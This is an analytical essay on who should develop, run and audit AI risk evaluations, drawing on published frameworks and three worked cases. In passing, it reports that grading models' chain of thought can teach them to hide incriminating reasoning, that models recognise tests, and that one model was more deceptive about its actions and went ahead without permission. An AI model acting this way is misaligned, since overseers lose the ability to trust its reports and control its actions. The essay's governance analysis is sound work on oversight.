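Outside review of a provider's argument can work on a small scale. OpenAI discovered that in some training runs, the programs that graded its models had been able to read the models' written-out reasoning, which could teach a model to hide incriminating thoughts. OpenAI published an analysis of whether this had made its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI had the training data and did the analysis, and Redwood assessed whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

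Buck, of Redwood, calls the first job fact generation and the second evidence analysis. He thinks third parties should generate only a small share of the relevant facts, that the two jobs need different skills, and that one organisation need not do both. This fits the safety-case division well, but outsiders who only analyse the provider's facts can't find problems the provider never looked for. METR found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring by running its own attacks on the system. A reviewer should therefore be able to order new tests, even if someone else runs them.

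Some of the 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted the same division of labour for risk models, which map the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely and severe each outcome is. The workshop report stresses that when a risk model helps set limits for a whole industry, people must also see the process as independent and open to challenge.

The main difficulty is that nobody can check these models against experience. An insurer can compare its flood model with records of past floods, but these AI catastrophes have never happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Small disagreements about the inputs can also produce very different answers. If an attack has three steps and experts put each step's chance of success between 10% and 30%, the whole attack's chance of success is between 0.1% and 2.7%. A provider could honestly choose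 the low figures and a critic the high ones.

Participants suggested partial checks, such as varying each input to see which ones change the result. Modellers can also test one step at a time, for example by measuring in a trial how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and compare the result with the risk model's estimate. If the provider lists its assumptions and the evidence for each, outsiders can tell which ones a new incident has undermined. Most participants wanted such incidents to trigger updates, because a fixed schedule could leave a risk model out of date for months.

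### Should silence count against a company?

If a company refuses to give an evaluator the records of a monitoring system, the evaluator can rate the company on a best guess or assume the worst. Buck points out that if the evaluator uses a best guess, a company whose records are worse than outsiders expect does better by hiding them. Assuming the worst removes that incentive, but the rating no longer estimates the real risk, and the company can tell its staff that the evaluator doesn't know what is going on. AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies on safety, at first gave Google a poor rating for security because it had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible.

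Readers who guess well already take silence into account, so the conflict can be smaller than it looks. Suppose four companies have risk scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, where 10 is the most dangerous. Readers know the four scores but not which company has which. If they assume a silent company is average, they give it a 5, so the companies at 2 and 4 disclose their records to get a better score. That leaves only the companies at 6 and 8 silent, so readers should now guess 7 for each. The company at 6 then has a reason to disclose too, and once it does, readers know the remaining silent company is the one at 8.

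This reasoning fails when a safe company has a good reason for secrecy. If the company at 4 can't publish its records without helping attackers, both it and the company at 8 may stay silent. The best guess for each is then 6, but an evaluator that assumes the worst gives both a 10, which is six points too high for the safer one. Counting silence against a company is therefore fairest when it could have shown the evidence in confidence to someone such as an embedded evaluator or an official with a security clearance.

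A company may also keep quiet about a danger it can't yet remedy because it worries that someone will use the disclosure against it in court. Workshop participants suggested safe harbours for such disclosures, and a system in which trusted technical bodies see details that the public does not.

Kalkar and her co-authors instead recommend letting evaluators report that they had insufficient evidence. This is more honest than a score based on a guess, but if a release goes ahead whenever nobody has found a fault, "insufficient evidence" has the same effect as a pass.

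The two approaches work better together when different people apply them. The evaluator could report its best estimate, the range of plausible values and the requests the company refused. Whoever decides on the release would then use the worst value in the range. Suppose the limit is a 5% risk, and the evaluator's best estimate is 3%, with a range of 1–15%. The company can't release the model yet, but it can open its records, which might narrow the range to 1–4%, below the limit. This gives the company a reason to cooperate without the evaluator having to exaggerate its estimate.

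The report should also say why evidence is missing. For example, Apollo's results for Astra proved little because Apollo had too little time and the model often recognised the tests. OpenAI could have given Apollo more time, but nobody yet has a reliable way to stop a capable model from noticing a test. In both cases the provider still hasn't proved that its model is safe. But the second gap is due to a limit of current science, so an evaluator shouldn't count it as secrecy.

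### Two methods for assigning the work

Deciding that the provider must prove safety leaves open who should do the testing. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for an answer in nine existing systems of inspection. These cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They divide an audit, a term that for them includes evaluations, into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Their method has three steps:

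1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are poorly understood, checking the company's claims is expensive, or the information is sensitive.
2. Ask who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. This matters more when the audit is less critical or when there are many audits to do.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits: a public body, an outsider appointed by one, an outsider chosen by the company, or the company itself.

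Cybersecurity at nuclear plants is critical, so public bodies judge the evidence and help collect it. Radio devices are numerous and fairly harmless, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most critical model tests, particularly those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could do most governance and security audits, as well as tests that use only a model's answers.

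The study describes how these systems divide the work but doesn't assess how well they perform. It describes public bodies as central to all three stages in aviation, yet the FAA had delegated much of the assessment of the 737 MAX's MCAS system to Boeing. The staffing estimates are also rough. Stein and colleagues scaled other regulators' staff to the size of the US AI industry and got 100 to 200 people based on the medical device system and 1,250 to 2,000 based on the nuclear one, then settled on an estimate in the hundreds.

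Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (January 2025), adapt this approach to a narrower question, which is who should create a test. They consider four options: a government institute, the institute together with contractors, third parties with grants, and the AI company. Their abstract promises nine criteria, but the list has eight. Four concern the risk:

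- the expertise it requires;
- the sensitivity of the information;
- how urgently someone needs the test;
- whether the developer of the test has a good incentive to prevent the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it needs;
- what it costs to develop;
- the technical skill it requires;
- how easily someone else can verify that it works.

The first criterion is the ability to create the test. Among those who can, the choice depends on who would be fastest and most efficient, and who is independent enough given the importance of the risk. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, a public body should ask whether, and how soon, it would notice that a test didn't work.

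| | Stein and colleagues | Thurnherr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Developing tests, collecting evidence and judging it | Developing tests |
| Deciding factor | Criticality first, then efficiency | Capability first, then speed and independence |
| Urgent risks | No separate rule | The quickest capable developer |
| Payment | Public money and industry fees | AI companies should arguably pay most of it |
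| Liability | Not assigned | Government institutes could accept it for third parties at first |
| Choice of host | Not assigned | Not assigned, though outsiders could develop tests on company servers |

Agreement between the two methods is weak confirmation, because three people worked on both papers. Some contributors to the second paper also worked for Apollo and SecureBio, which could benefit from grants to third parties. Neither paper gives its criteria numerical weights, so two readers could apply the same method to the same test and reach different answers.

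The next table applies the methods to three cases and uses the evidence on hosting, payment and accidents where the methods leave gaps. Its assignments are reasonable, but others could also fit the criteria.

| | Classified biology test | Alignment assessment during training | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Developer supplies the weights and a version without refusals | Developer supplies checkpoints and training records | Model company supplies the model; deployer builds the tool |
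| Evaluator | Government institute | Developer, with embedded outsiders | Outside bias tester |
| Host | Government, on classified computers | Developer | Deployer, while the model company serves the model |
| Auditor | Cleared body outside the institute's department | Organisation separate from the embedded evaluator | Regulator or accredited firm, on a sample of tools |
| Work | Institute writes and scores the test; developer's engineers help it get the model's best performance | Developer runs all planned tests; outsiders repeat some and add secret ones | Tester compares results between groups, using the deployer's records |
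| Cost | Public money for classified expertise; developer's fees for the rest | Developer, through a fund it doesn't control | Deployer |
| Proof | Developer, before release | Developer, before each stage | Deployer for the tool; model company for its claims about the model |
| Liability | Developer for the release; government for leaks or escapes from its computers | Developer | Deployer to applicants; model company for false claims or unannounced changes |

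### A test that needs classified biological knowledge

Suppose a government wants to test whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, and the test has to draw on secret research. Both methods give the work to a public body. Thurnherr and colleagues use almost this example and conclude that a government institute should develop the test in-house, because the work requires classified information and deep access to the model. Stein and colleagues would also have public bodies or their appointees collect and judge the evidence, perhaps in a team that includes senior people from the AI company.

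Hosting is harder because the institute can't send secret questions to the provider's ordinary servers. The model has to run on the government's computers instead, which creates another copy of the weights to protect. A protected enclave could avoid this in principle, but no published prototype has run one of the largest models.

The provider also has to answer evidence that most of its staff can't see. If the institute reports that the model failed, the provider can't tell whether a scoring error caused the result unless it has a few employees with security clearances who could examine the questions and challenge the scoring. Without them, it would have to accept the finding or ask the cleared auditor to review it. The institute should have to show someone outside its own department that the test works, though it doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

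Governments shouldn't use the need for secrecy to justify taking over all biological testing. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of it requires no security clearance, including tests of how well a model helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure. For the risk that a model helps people through public information, they recommend giving grants to several third parties and possibly requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

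The methods can conflict when time is short. If a dangerous model is already on sale and the test needs no secrets, Thurnherr and colleagues would give more weight to speed, which could favour a non-profit or even the provider. Stein and colleagues would still start from how critical the test is, which favours the government. One solution is to let whichever body is quickest test first and have the institute repeat the work.

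### An alignment assessment during training

The methods are least helpful for an alignment assessment during training, because their criteria conflict. Stein and colleagues' criteria favour a public body, because the risk is uncertain and potentially severe, the training methods are secret, and the provider has an interest in a good result. But the tests need early versions of one particular model, skills that few people outside the companies have, and results quickly enough to stop a run, which are reasons to choose the company under Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria. Their question about verification, however, counts against the company, since a public body might take months to notice that an alignment test didn't work.

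Splitting the work avoids having to choose one body to do it all. The developer runs its tests throughout training, because only it can do so at every checkpoint. Embedded outsiders repeat a sample of those tests and add others that the developer hasn't seen and can't train against. An auditor from a third organisation checks the list of planned tests and the alerts against the logs, which it can do without redoing the technical work.

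The developer should have to prove its case again at each stage, because a model gains more freedom as it moves from training to use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company already requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before release. During training, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it relies more on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. The proof at that stage is therefore mainly about the barriers around the model.

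Passing one stage doesn't show that the tests were good enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model that could work for long periods failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A safety case written before that trial would have relied on tests that missed the problem. The developer therefore has to reopen its case when new failures appear, and the outsiders should be able to demand this.

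OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can accept a failing result from its own assessment. According to an account by the Wall Street Journal's Maxwell Zeff, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. But Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Safety and sales both gave OpenAI reason not to release the model, so the case doesn't show what the company would do when they conflict.

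### A hiring tool built on another company's model

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a language model it rents from an AI company. None of the published methods covers this case. Stein and colleagues exclude audits of products. Thurnherr and colleagues discuss tests of AI models, but all their examples concern weapons or hacking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* leaves out algorithmic bias, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks.

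The reasoning of Stein and colleagues still gives a plausible answer for hiring tools if we extend it. An unfair hiring tool can harm many people, but the harm is well understood, an auditor can measure it without seeing inside the model, and there could be thousands of tools to check. The case therefore resembles that of radio devices, which private testers check under public oversight. The criteria of Thurnherr and colleagues also allow the deployer to develop the test, since others can easily verify it.

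The provider's role here is split between the AI company, which controls the weights, and the deployer, which writes the instructions, chooses what the model sees about each applicant and has the results. If the tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. A long-standing American rule of thumb treats anything below 80% as a warning sign. The AI company couldn't have calculated the 70% figure, because it doesn't have the records or control how the deployer uses its model.

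American employment law already divides the burden of proof in such cases. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a rejected applicant first has to show that a particular hiring practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The employer, who has most of the evidence on the next point, then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative.

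The first step is hard for an applicant who knows only that their own application failed. New York City addresses this by requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The employer can choose and pay the auditor, so the incentive problem of the company-pays model remains. A regulator could reduce that problem by repeating a random sample of the audits, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

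The AI company has a smaller burden, but the deployer can't carry it for the company. If the company claims that its model treats names from different ethnic groups alike, it should have to support that claim. It should also warn deployers before it changes the model, because a bias audit from March is weak evidence about a tool that runs on a different model in June. The contract could require the company to keep the old version available until the deployer has tested the new one. If the company switches versions without warning and the tool starts to reject qualified applicants, the deployer would still be accountable to them, but it could claim its losses from the AI company.
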